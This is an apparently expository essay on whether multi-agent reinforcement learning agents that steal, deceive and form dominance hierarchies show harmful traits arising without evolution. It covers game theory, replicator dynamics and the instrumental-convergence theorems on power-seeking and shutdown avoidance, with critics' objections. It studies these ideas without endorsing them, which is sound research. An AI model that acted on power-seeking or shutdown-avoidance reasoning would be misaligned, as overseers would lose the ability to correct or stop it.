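# Theft, deception and dominance in multi-agent reinforcement learning: do they show that harmful traits need no evolutionary history?

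## The convergence argument and what trained agents could add to it

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error inside one simulated world, where each affects what the others experience. Since about 2017, researchers have reported trained programs that chase rivals away from food, take what others have gathered, mislead opponents, or settle into an order of who yields to whom. Many kinds of animals do the same, but the programs start out as random numbers and have no evolutionary past. They might therefore offer a test of an old argument from biology that a behaviour which appears repeatedly in unrelated animals is probably a response to a shared problem and owes little to the history of any one lineage.

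Biologists speak of convergent evolution when separate lineages arrive at similar traits independently. The convergence argument reasons from such cases to their cause:

1. Two or more lineages have the same trait.
2. Their last common ancestor lacked it, so they cannot have inherited it from that ancestor.
3. The lineages live with a similar problem, and the trait helps with that problem.
4. The problem therefore probably produced the trait, and will tend to produce it in other lineages that face it.

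The textbook example of convergence is the streamlined body shared by sharks, tunas, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, reports the usual reasoning that it is hard to see what process other than natural selection could have given fast swimmers of such different ancestry the same shape. This is a persuasive explanation of animals that already exist. But Step 4 is also a prediction about lineages or machines that nobody has yet seen, and most of the argument's problems are in that prediction.

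### Theft, deception and rank in distant animals

Theft means taking a resource that another individual has gathered or produced and giving nothing in return. Magnificent frigatebirds get some of their food this way. In *Interspecific and intraspecific foraging differentiation of neighbouring tropical seabirds*, Austin, De Pascalis and colleagues (2021) fitted 16 brown boobies on the Cayman Islands with miniature video cameras. Frigatebirds attacked the larger females, which tended to fish near the coast, but never the smaller males, which flew further out. Other birds also steal. In *Food stealing in birds*, Morand-Ferron, Sol and Lefebvre (2007) collected 856 reports of one species robbing another, and the thieves included 197 species from 33 families.

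Some small spiders live in the webs of larger ones and steal the prey. *Origin and diversification of free-living stick spiders of Sri Lanka* dates the start of this habit in one group, the Argyrodinae, to about 14 million years ago. The ancestors of birds and spiders diverged more than 500 million years ago, so the frigatebird and the spider evolved theft separately. Robber bees are another case, since they descend from bees that did not rob, according to *Repeated evolution of soldier sub-castes suggests parasitism drives social complexity*.

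Deception is behaviour that benefits one individual by making another act on a false belief or prediction, whether or not the deceiver consciously intends it. A courting male mourning cuttlefish can show male courtship colours to a female on one side of his body and female colours to a rival male on the other, and the rival then does not interrupt the courtship. Brown, Garwood and Williamson (2012), in *It pays to cheat*, observed this display 39 per cent of the time in groups of two males and one female, and never in any other social setting. The evidence came from photographs of 108 groups over six years, according to Live Science's *Tricky Cuttlefish Put on Gender-Bending Disguise*. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes how drongos, which are African songbirds, give alarm calls when there is no predator and steal the food of the pied babblers that respond.

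A dominance hierarchy is a stable pattern in which one member of each pair regularly takes a contested resource and the other yields. In 1922, Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe published the first account of a "pecking order" among hens. Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The centennial of the pecking order* that nearly all animal societies have some kind of hierarchy.

Paper wasps are about as distantly related to hens as spiders are. Several females often start a nest together in spring; one lays nearly all the eggs and the rest forage for her brood. In *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp*, Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues (2010) ranked 177 subordinates on 73 nests. They removed the top wasp from each nest, watched which of the others then stayed on the nest most, removed her in turn, and continued down the order. A low-ranking wasp can gain by waiting, since queens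 often die and the next in line inherits the nest.

### Where the inference can fail

Stephen Jay Gould thought that evolution depends more on history than on the problems organisms face. He argued that if the "tape of life" were rewound to the Cambrian period and replayed, chance extinctions would send evolution down a different path. Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. He argued that there are a finite number of niches, each with a finite number of engineering solutions, and that evolution keeps arriving at those solutions. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* recounts the dispute and raises the question many biologists now ask instead, which is under what circumstances evolution repeats itself. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reviewed experiments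 that replay evolution in the laboratory. They concluded that repeatable outcomes are common in these experiments, at least under a broad definition that counts changes in the same gene even when the mutations differ.

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, treat each case of convergence as a natural experiment and ask whether shared developmental machinery could explain the result. On their reading, Gould expected evolution to repeat itself wherever lineages build their bodies with the same inherited machinery, because that machinery makes some outcomes easy to reach. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition", and it gives no reason to expect the same outcome in a lineage with different machinery. Anolis lizards on separate Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same set of body types, but all of them started as anoles. Ant mimicry has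 evolved more than 70 times, but always in insects and spiders. A few repetitions across very different kinds of organism are better evidence that an outcome would recur elsewhere than dozens among close relatives.

Distance on the family tree is only a rough guide to whether traits evolved independently, since traits that look separate can depend on the same very old genes. The gene Pax-6, for example, helps to trigger eye development in both vertebrates and arthropods. Powell and Mariscal still count the complex eye as one of the best cases of true convergence because, they argue, Pax-6 does not determine the particular features that those eyes share. The antifreeze proteins of Arctic cod and Antarctic notothenioid fishes, which Losos cites, are a clearer example because they are nearly identical but come from different genes.

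Behaviour is harder to trace in this way. Bees and wasps evolved highly social living separately, yet *Shared genes related to aggression, rather than chemical communication* raises the possibility that any mechanisms they share for social life and reproduction are deeply conserved. Every animal in the comparison also has a nervous system that natural selection shaped for survival and reproduction, and adding more animal cases cannot remove that common factor.

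Then there are the definitions. The more loosely one describes a trait, the more lineages will turn out to have it, and the less that will mean. Powell and Mariscal contrast blubber with insulation, and insulation with "strategies for maintaining viable internal temperatures", which covers almost anything alive. All three of the behaviours above invite the same slide:

- Theft shades into scrounging. Agnarsson (2025), in *Spiders as superhosts and secondary kleptoparasites*, points out that the cost to the victim runs from heavy to nil, and can change with the season in one and the same pair of species.
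- Deception depends on what a signal normally means. Golden snub-nosed monkeys give more apparently false alarms when competition for food is high, but *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* allows that the call may be a general alert or a cry of distress.
- Early students of primate rank used access to food and mating success as stand-ins for dominance. Strauss and colleagues recount how later work found these measures to be only weakly related to aggression.

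Losos answers part of this well by comparing what traits do. Bird and bat wings are built differently, but both provide flight. By that standard, the cuttlefish and the drongo belong together, provided we can measure that in both cases another animal acts on false information and the deceiver gains.

Losos himself is cautious about linking traits to problems. A trait may have arisen for one purpose and proved useful for another. According to Brown and colleagues, cuttlefish evolved their colour changes to avoid predators and catch prey, and males then used the ability in courtship. One problem may also have several solutions. Burrowing rodents dig with their forelegs, hind legs or teeth, depending on the species. Losos therefore wants other evidence alongside convergence, and the most demanding kind recreates the conditions in which the trait first arose. The biologist John Endler did something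 like this with Trinidadian guppies, which are drab where predators live and colourful where they do not. He moved guppies from pools with predators to predator-free pools upstream, and the transplanted populations rapidly became more colourful.

### Whether a drive to dominate needs evolution

Trained agents allow a more extreme version of the guppy test, because an experimenter can design the problem from scratch and give it to learners that have no ancestors. For Powell and Mariscal, the ideal evidence would be many independent histories of life with different starting conditions. Biologists have only one history to study, but simulations can produce thousands. The two are still wary of simulations, and put them among the methods whose results may not carry over to evolution on the largest scale. That concern matters less when the question is what programs will learn, because the simulation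 then contains actual learning programs, though very simple ones.

The question matters in practice because it bears on an argument that the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They wrote that people expect intelligent machines to seek power because, in our own primate history, intelligence led to social dominance, and dominance to reproductive success. But they argued that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination", because intelligence is only a means to ends that natural selection supplied. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct, which means their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

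To support this, Zador and LeCun compared species. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males frequently fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males occasionally fight, over access to females. Zador and LeCun inferred that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The comparison does separate dominance from intelligence, but competition could explain the fighting just as well as testosterone. Zador and LeCun themselves say that male elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate, and the paper wasps that compete for a nest are all female.

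More recent defenders of the optimistic view focus less on whether AI has an evolutionary past and more on what kind of selection it undergoes now. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares today's systems to domesticated animals, because designers, customers and regulators select them mostly for friendliness. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examined the evolutionary analogy at length in *The Selfish Machine*. Three biologists and AI scholars pushed back in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with a warning about "Evolvable AI", and Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that he has submitted a reply.

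Both sides of that exchange are arguing about natural selection. A different view holds that competition and optimisation are enough to produce harmful traits without it. The best-known form of this view is instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls it the argument that most commentators use. A more modest form holds that if pushing a rival aside brings an agent more reward in training, the agent will tend to learn to do it, whatever its history. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list "undesirable dispositions from competition" as a risk, separately from the dispositions that a system may pick up from human data.

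Studying more animal lineages cannot settle this disagreement, because all animals have faced both competition and natural selection. Agents that learn from reward alone have faced competition but not natural selection. If they come to steal, deceive and dominate, then Zador and LeCun are wrong to suppose that such behaviour has to come from natural selection. Zador and LeCun could still reply that the agents have learned tactics and not acquired drives. An agent that always takes the apple has learned that taking apples is rewarded, which does not show that it would seek power over others where power brought no reward. They could also say that people set the reward.

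### Two agents and one apple

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by more reward. Its environment is the simulated world it acts in, which consists of the rules, the available actions, what the agent can observe, and the rewards.

Put two agents, A and B, beside one apple. In every round each agent either reaches or holds back. An agent that reaches alone gets the apple and a reward of 1. If both reach, they fight, the apple spoils, and each receives −1. Holding back always brings 0. Each agent keeps a running estimate of what reaching is worth, which starts at 0, and after every attempt it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

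new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Here the agent usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally tries the other one. If the estimates are equal, it picks at random.

Suppose that A happens to reach alone in the first two rounds. Its estimate rises to 0.1 and then 0.19. In round three both reach. A's estimate falls to 0.071, which is still better than the 0 it gets for holding back, but B's falls to −0.1, which is worse than 0. From then on A usually reaches and B usually holds back. Each apple that A takes unopposed pulls its estimate up towards 1, and B's occasional attempts mostly end in a fight and another −1. Before long an observer would see one agent take the apple and the other give way.

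The program contains no instruction for B to yield, and neither agent has any notion of the other as a rival. They are independent learners, meaning that each learns from its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. If training started again with different luck in the opening rounds, B might end up with the apple. Researchers therefore do several training runs, each a complete training from a fresh random start, to see how often a result recurs. Real experiments usually replace A's single estimate with neural networks that have many thousands of adjustable numbers, but the rules can be almost this simple. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, obtained whole hierarchies from a standard learning algorithm and a game not much more complex than this one.

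A little algebra shows how much depends on the rules. Let q be the probability that the rival reaches, and c the cost of a fight. Reaching then brings, on average,

(1 − q) − c × q

and this is better than holding back whenever q is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is one half. With c = 0.1 it is about 0.91, so an agent can still learn to give way, but only to a rival that almost always reaches. Now let two agents that reach together share the apple peacefully, half each. Reaching brings 1 − q/2, which is never less than a half, and so it beats holding back no matter what the rival does. Neither agent learns to yield, and the ranking never forms.

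### Generic trait or design artefact

The ranking in the apple game may reveal something about learners in general, or it may only reflect the experimenter's decision to write −1 into the rules. The same uncertainty applies to every experiment in this field. A generic trait is one that many different optimisers acquire when they face the same kind of problem. A design artefact is a result fixed by the experimenter's choice of rules, so it is no evidence about optimisers in general.

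Both hypotheses predict that the behaviour will change when the environment does, so such a change can't by itself decide between them. Endler's guppies became less drab after he removed their predators, and nobody concludes that their earlier drabness was an artefact of the pool. The two hypotheses differ over which environmental changes should affect the behaviour.

If yielding is a generic trait, it should persist through any change that leaves the contest in place, such as a larger map, another learning algorithm, more agents, or half the penalty for fighting. It should fade as apples become plentiful. It should also appear in environments where researchers weren't looking for it, with agents producing it from general-purpose actions like moving and picking things up. If yielding is an artefact, it should depend on a particular rule and disappear when that rule is removed, even if apples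 remain just as scarce.

Changing the learning algorithm is a weaker test than it seems, because a result can be reproducible across algorithms and still be an artefact of the environment's rules. If those rules leave only one profitable action, every competent learner will find it, whichever algorithm it uses.

The apple game provides evidence for both readings. Yielding survives any positive cost of fighting, which favours the generic reading, but disappears under peaceful sharing, which favours the other. How to interpret these results depends on how common costly fights are outside the game. Powell and Mariscal use the term "scope" for how widely a regularity holds, which is limited by its most restrictive condition. Beetle-pollinated flowers have evolved more than 20 times but would never evolve on a planet without beetles, whereas vessels for carrying water depend on little besides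 physics. Costly fights are probably closer to the vessels in how few special conditions they need, but we can't assume the same of a rule that gives an agent a ready-made "steal" action and rewards it for using it.

Their warning about independence also applies to trained agents. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations, which rules out a fluke of one training run, but all of them shared one algorithm and one set of rules, so, like the anoles on their islands, they are not fully independent. A handful of results from different research groups, using different algorithms in worlds built for different purposes, would be stronger evidence.

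Negative results need the same scrutiny as positive ones. Agents will not steal in a world whose rules give them no way to take another's goods. Where they can steal but can also guard, trade or move away, they may respond to scarcity in one of those other ways, much as some rodents dig with their teeth rather than their claws.

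## What game theory and learning theory predict

In the apple game, we could work out when an agent would learn to give way with a few lines of algebra, without running a program. Game theory does this for whole families of games. It uses the reward from each combination of choices to work out which choices reward-seeking agents can end up making, and learning theory describes how they get there.

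### Greed and fear

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off when all make it. For two players who can each cooperate or defect, four numbers describe it. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, for sucker. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

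1. R > P. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.
2. R > S. A cooperator does better with another cooperator than with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S. Two cooperators earn more between them than a cooperator and a defector do.
4. T > R or P > S, or both. There is some reason to defect.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player's own reward is as follows:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
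|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

The first three conditions hold, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4. Both halves of the fourth also hold, since 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. A player therefore scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only its own policy. Yet it gives each player 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

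Leibo and colleagues call T > R greed, because a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. They call P > S fear, because a player that expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has both, but a social dilemma needs only one. Chicken, for instance, has only greed.

Fear that a partner won't cooperate can prevent cooperation even without greed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, analyzes a version of the stag hunt in which two hunters get 4 each if they hunt stag together. Hunting hare brings 3 whatever the other does, and hunting stag alone brings 1. Neither hunter gains by exploiting the other, because switching to hare while the other hunts stag cuts one's own reward from 4 to 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

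Garrido-Merchán then calculated what happens in the long run if the players revise their choices one at a time and usually pick whichever has the higher payoff. With a lot of randomness in their choices, they spend 26 per cent of the time hunting stag together and 43 per cent hunting hare together. With less randomness, the figures are 11.5 and 85 per cent, and with very little, they hunt hare together more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Hare is favoured because it is safer: if a partner mistakenly hunts hare, a stag hunter's payoff drops from 4 to 1, while a hare hunter loses nothing from a partner's mistake.

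So trained agents that fail to cooperate have not necessarily learned to exploit one another. We have to look at the payoffs to know. Not every fight over food is a social dilemma, either. In the apple game, an agent that holds back gets nothing whether or not the other agent does the same, so R equals S and the second condition fails. The third also fails, because the pair does better when one agent eats the apple than when neither does.

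### Learning as selection among actions

An equilibrium is a place where learning could stop, but whether learners reach it depends on how they learn. One of the simplest rules bears the name of the economist John Cross. An agent has a probability p for each of its actions. It chooses an action, receives a reward u between 0 and 1, and adjusts the probabilities:

chosen action: new p = p + αu(1 − p)

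every other action: new p = p − αup

Here α is a small number that sets the step size. Every action gets a boost when the agent tries it, and the boost is bigger when the action brings more reward.

To find the average effect on some action i, we need to consider two cases. With probability p_i the agent chooses i, and p_i then rises by αu_i(1 − p_i). With probability p_j it chooses some other action j, and p_i falls by αu_j p_i. Adding these up gives

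expected change in p_i = αp_i[u_i(1 − p_i) − Σ p_j u_j], where the sum runs over every action except i,

= αp_i(u_i − ū)

where u_i is the average reward for action i, given what the other agents are currently doing, and ū is the agent's average reward over all its actions. An action gains probability if it pays better than the agent's average and loses probability if it pays worse.

Biologists already used this equation in evolutionary game theory, where it is called the replicator equation. There, p_i is the share of a population that plays strategy i, and u_i is that strategy's reproductive success. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that this kind of learning converges to the replicator equation as the steps shrink toward zero. They described the result as "a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

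We can use it to predict what two such learners will do in the prisoner's dilemma. If we divide the rewards by 4 so that they lie between 0 and 1, the reward for defecting is always 0.25 higher than the reward for cooperating. The expected change in x, the probability that a player defects, is therefore 0.25αx(1 − x), which is positive whenever x lies strictly between 0 and 1. If both players start by defecting half the time and α is 0.01, they will defect 99 per cent of the time after roughly 1,840 rounds. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) reports the same outcome for an infinitely large population of Cross learners.

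*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several kinds of reinforcement learning, besides Cross's rule, that lead to the replicator equation. Some researchers now design algorithms from the equation, as in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025).

### Where the equation stops fitting

The match is exact only in the limit of tiny steps, and then only over a fixed, finite stretch of time. Larger steps can change the outcome. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents play rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and learn by a standard rule called multiplicative weights. In the limit of tiny steps, this rule circles the equilibrium without getting closer or further away. With a step size of 0.1, the agents spiralled outwards, and after 2,000 steps one agent's probability of playing rock had gone from 0.4 to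 0.138. A researcher who stopped training there might report an aversion to rock, when the agent was only passing through one phase of a cycle.

Another difference is that most practical learners explore, meaning they keep trying actions that look bad, whereas under the replicator equation an action whose probability reaches zero never returns. In the equation, exploration acts like mutation, pushing the probabilities back towards equality. This match is exact for one variant of Q-learning and approximate for ordinary Q-learning. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the value of each action, as the agents in the apple game did.

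Suppose a "temperature" τ sets how much the agents explore. In the prisoner's dilemma with its original rewards, learning then settles where each player defects with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)), which is 98 per cent at a temperature of 0.25 and 73 per cent at a temperature of 1. Exploration can have larger effects in other games. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes earlier work by Leonardos and Piliouras in which changing the amount of exploration altered which equilibria were stable. It also notes that most of this theory covers one-shot games, where the players' actions bring rewards but don't change the environment. In a simulated world with food, by contrast, an agent that eats an apple changes what everyone can do next.

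Policy gradient methods, which train many modern agents, depart from the equation even without exploration. An ordinary policy gradient learner has a score for each action, converts the scores into probabilities, and adjusts the scores to raise its expected reward. Suppose there are two actions and the better one gives Δ more reward. Cross's rule raises the better action's probability x at a rate of x(1 − x)Δ, while policy gradient raises it at a rate of 2x²(1 − x)²Δ. If the agent chooses the better action 1 per cent of the time, policy gradient improves about fifty times more slowly. With three or more actions, the best one can lose probability for a while if it is rare and another good action is common. An agent that almost never steals might take a very long time to learn that stealing increases its reward, and a shorter training run would show no theft.

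The replicator equation treats each probability as a separate number, but a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers in every situation. Learning to chase a rival near the apples may therefore also change how the agent behaves where there are no apples.

### What this does to the agents as evidence

The replicator result both helps the convergence argument and creates a problem for it. It helps by explaining how a program and a wasp could arrive at the same behaviour with no common history, since in both cases behaviour that does better than average becomes more common. It also weakens Zador and LeCun's appeal to natural selection, because reward acts on an agent's actions in much the same way as reproduction acts on the strategies in a population.

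But this does not give the agent a survival instinct. In a Cross learner, actions become more or less probable, while the agent itself neither reproduces nor dies. The equation reinforces self-preservation only if it brings reward.

If a learner and an evolving population obey the same equation, they will behave the same way whenever they face the same payoffs. Running the learner would then only confirm the theorem, not provide independent evidence. Powell and Mariscal's worry about shared machinery applies here too, because the learner and the population share a rule for updating probabilities.

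For simple learners, "do more of what is rewarded" seems close to a generic trait, because almost any optimiser will follow some version of it. But the resulting behaviour also depends on the payoffs. A wasp's payoffs come from nests, seasons and other wasps, while a program's come from rules that somebody wrote. The theorem guarantees the behaviour only if the payoffs are the same, and whether they are is the point in dispute between the generic reading and the artefact reading. The agents that fit the equation worst, such as large networks that explore in changing worlds, therefore provide more independent evidence.

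### Power as a means to most goals

The results so far all start from known rewards. Instrumental convergence is a bolder idea because it is supposed to hold for agents whose goals we don't know. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom's list of means useful for almost any end includes staying alive, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Whether an agent wants to make paperclips or cure diseases, it can't do so if someone switches it off.

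In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this mathematically. They had the dispute with LeCun and Zador in mind and wanted to know whether worries about power-seeking came only from treating machines as people. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state has a reward. They then asked what share of possible reward functions, meaning ways of assigning rewards to states, would make it best to keep options open.

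In a small example, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three places where it can stay indefinitely. It maximises only its long-run average reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest reward in six of them, and entering the room is better in the other 18. Whenever a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the three places gives a reward function that favours staying on.

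Turner and colleagues generalised this. Suppose that the futures open to the agent after action A include a copy of all the futures open after action B, identical except for the names of the states, and that no other action leads to either set of states. Then, among the rearrangements of any reward function, A is optimal at least as often as B. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), showed that more symmetry in the environment can strengthen the tendency. For a toy environment in the original paper, the follow-up raised the minimum share of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters. In Pac-Man, where staying alive leads to a vast number of possible states, it suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

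They also gave a definition of power:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't influence. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can collect only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in permanently has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

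An optimal action can lead to less power in this sense, so it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues built an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet with random rewards the first is optimal only a third of the time.

The original theorem makes the strong assumptions that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that its policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. But both results still rely on counting reward functions, which is the step critics attack most.

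### Objections and replies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflated. Having resources may be useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that they are worth pursuing. For example, being a billionaire would help many people with their projects, but most of them sensibly don't try to become one.

Gallow then calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. For a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more acts, or later choices, the agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose paths that offer more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival or resources, and concluded that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false".

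Choosing the action that leaves more options open can reduce an agent's chance of survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More possible plans begin with the gun than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that commits to a whole plan in advance will probably play. This result depends on letting the agent have desires about everything that happens along the way, including how many times it pulls the trigger. In the model of Turner and colleagues, rewards attach only to states, which is partly why the two results differ.

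Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue, and also objects to the counting itself. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then they have found an easy way to make agents harmless. If they instead say that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

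Thorstad also argues that rearranged rewards are "motivationally inert". Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped. But upbringing and moral learning made the swapped values unlikely, so it isn't just luck that this person does not rob her. Likewise, to predict an AI system we need to know which goals its training tends to produce, and the theorem does not model training. This is the most damaging of the objections. Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of it by saying that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they thought it might be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

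The objection is weaker for agents in simulated worlds, because the experimenter chose the reward and anyone can look it up. But the theorem is also less useful when the goals are already known. Its best use may be to suggest an experiment in which researchers reward agents for many different things in the same world and see whether they still take resources from one another. If they do so only when the reward is for apples, the behaviour is due more to that particular reward than to optimisation in general.

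Other critics question the concepts behind the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, though Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

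*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the most careful defence so far, though it is more modest than the original thesis. Replying to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier work, Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another offers and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the agent's reach in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. These results are simple, but they cover survival, provided that an agent that stays alive could always get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

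Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and the theory often makes no prediction about such choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise any one to a probability of one half, leaving one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible will prefer the first position, which gives it a good outcome for certain instead of five times in six. An agent that values only one outcome will prefer the second, which gives it a one-half chance of that outcome instead of one third.

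Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is attractive under almost any goal. The thesis may predict rather little where many parties compete, none can hope to dominate, and seeking power is risky.

### Several learners at once

The agents in multi-agent experiments are usually in that second kind of world, but the power-seeking theorems are about a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán explains that an independent learner faces such an environment only while the other agents keep their policies unchanged. Once the others learn too, an action that used to earn a high reward may stop doing so.

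The theorems also leave open whether an agent that seeks power will take it from others. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but said they did not yet understand when or why this would happen. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power only if they want different things and will not defer. Even then, the loser need not be ruined. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors.

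Game theory deals with several agents, but it needs the payoffs first, and in a simulated world nobody knows them in advance. Agents choose moves such as turning left or stepping forward, not whether to cooperate or defect. Leibo and colleagues therefore train agents first, then measure some aspect of their behaviour, such as how often they attack. They count policies below one threshold as cooperative and policies above another as defecting. They then play these policies against each other to get values for R, P, S and T, and check the four conditions. This makes the theory usable in complicated worlds, but the payoffs now result from training and depend on where the researchers set the thresholds.

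The payoffs also do not determine what form defection will take. The prisoner's dilemma predicts that simple learners will defect, but it has no goods that one player has gathered and another could steal. Both players get the same rewards for the same choices, so the game gives no reason for one to rank above the other. Neither player knows anything the other might need to find out, so there is nothing to lie about.

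## Fighting over food and holding territory

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained agents in a small game called Gathering, which other groups have reused ever since.

### Gathering

Two agents move around a grid on which some squares hold apples. An agent that steps on an apple receives a reward of 1, and the apple disappears for a fixed number of steps before it grows back. An agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove a rival from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses any reward from a hit, so an attacker can gain only time alone with the apples.

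Each agent learns independently with a deep Q-network. This works like the running estimate in the apple game, except that a neural network estimates the value of each of the eight actions from the part of the grid the agent can see. At the start of training the agents choose every action at random, and by the end they still choose one in ten at random.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to regrow and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. After 40 million training steps (40,000 games of 1,000 steps each), they counted how often the agents fired and divided by the time that both were in play. Without that correction, an agent that often hit its rival would seem less aggressive than it was, because it had nobody to fire at while the rival was out. Agents fired more often where apples regrew slowly or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early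 in training, and when further training changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it.

An agent gains by removing a rival only if apples are scarce and the rival stays away long enough. Suppose an agent can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If only 20 regrow in that time, two equally quick agents get 10 each, but an agent that keeps its rival out gets all 20. If 40 regrow, both agents already get as many as they can pick, so neither gains by removing the other. Now suppose that apples are scarce and that the attacker loses one apple because hitting the rival takes 10 steps. Removing the rival for 100 steps brings 10 extra apples, but removing it for 5 steps brings only half an apple, which is less than the attacker lost.

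In the apple game, agents were more willing to give way when fights did more harm, because fighting hurt both sides. A longer removal time in Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues call the "cost of conflict", has the opposite effect. Only the agent that gets hit is harmed, so a longer removal gives each agent more reason to shoot first.

They then played peaceful policies against aggressive ones to measure the payoffs. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent did better if it removed a peaceful rival, an incentive called greed. It also did better if it fired back at an aggressive rival, an incentive called fear. Two agents that both fired took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fired was removed and never had the apples to itself.

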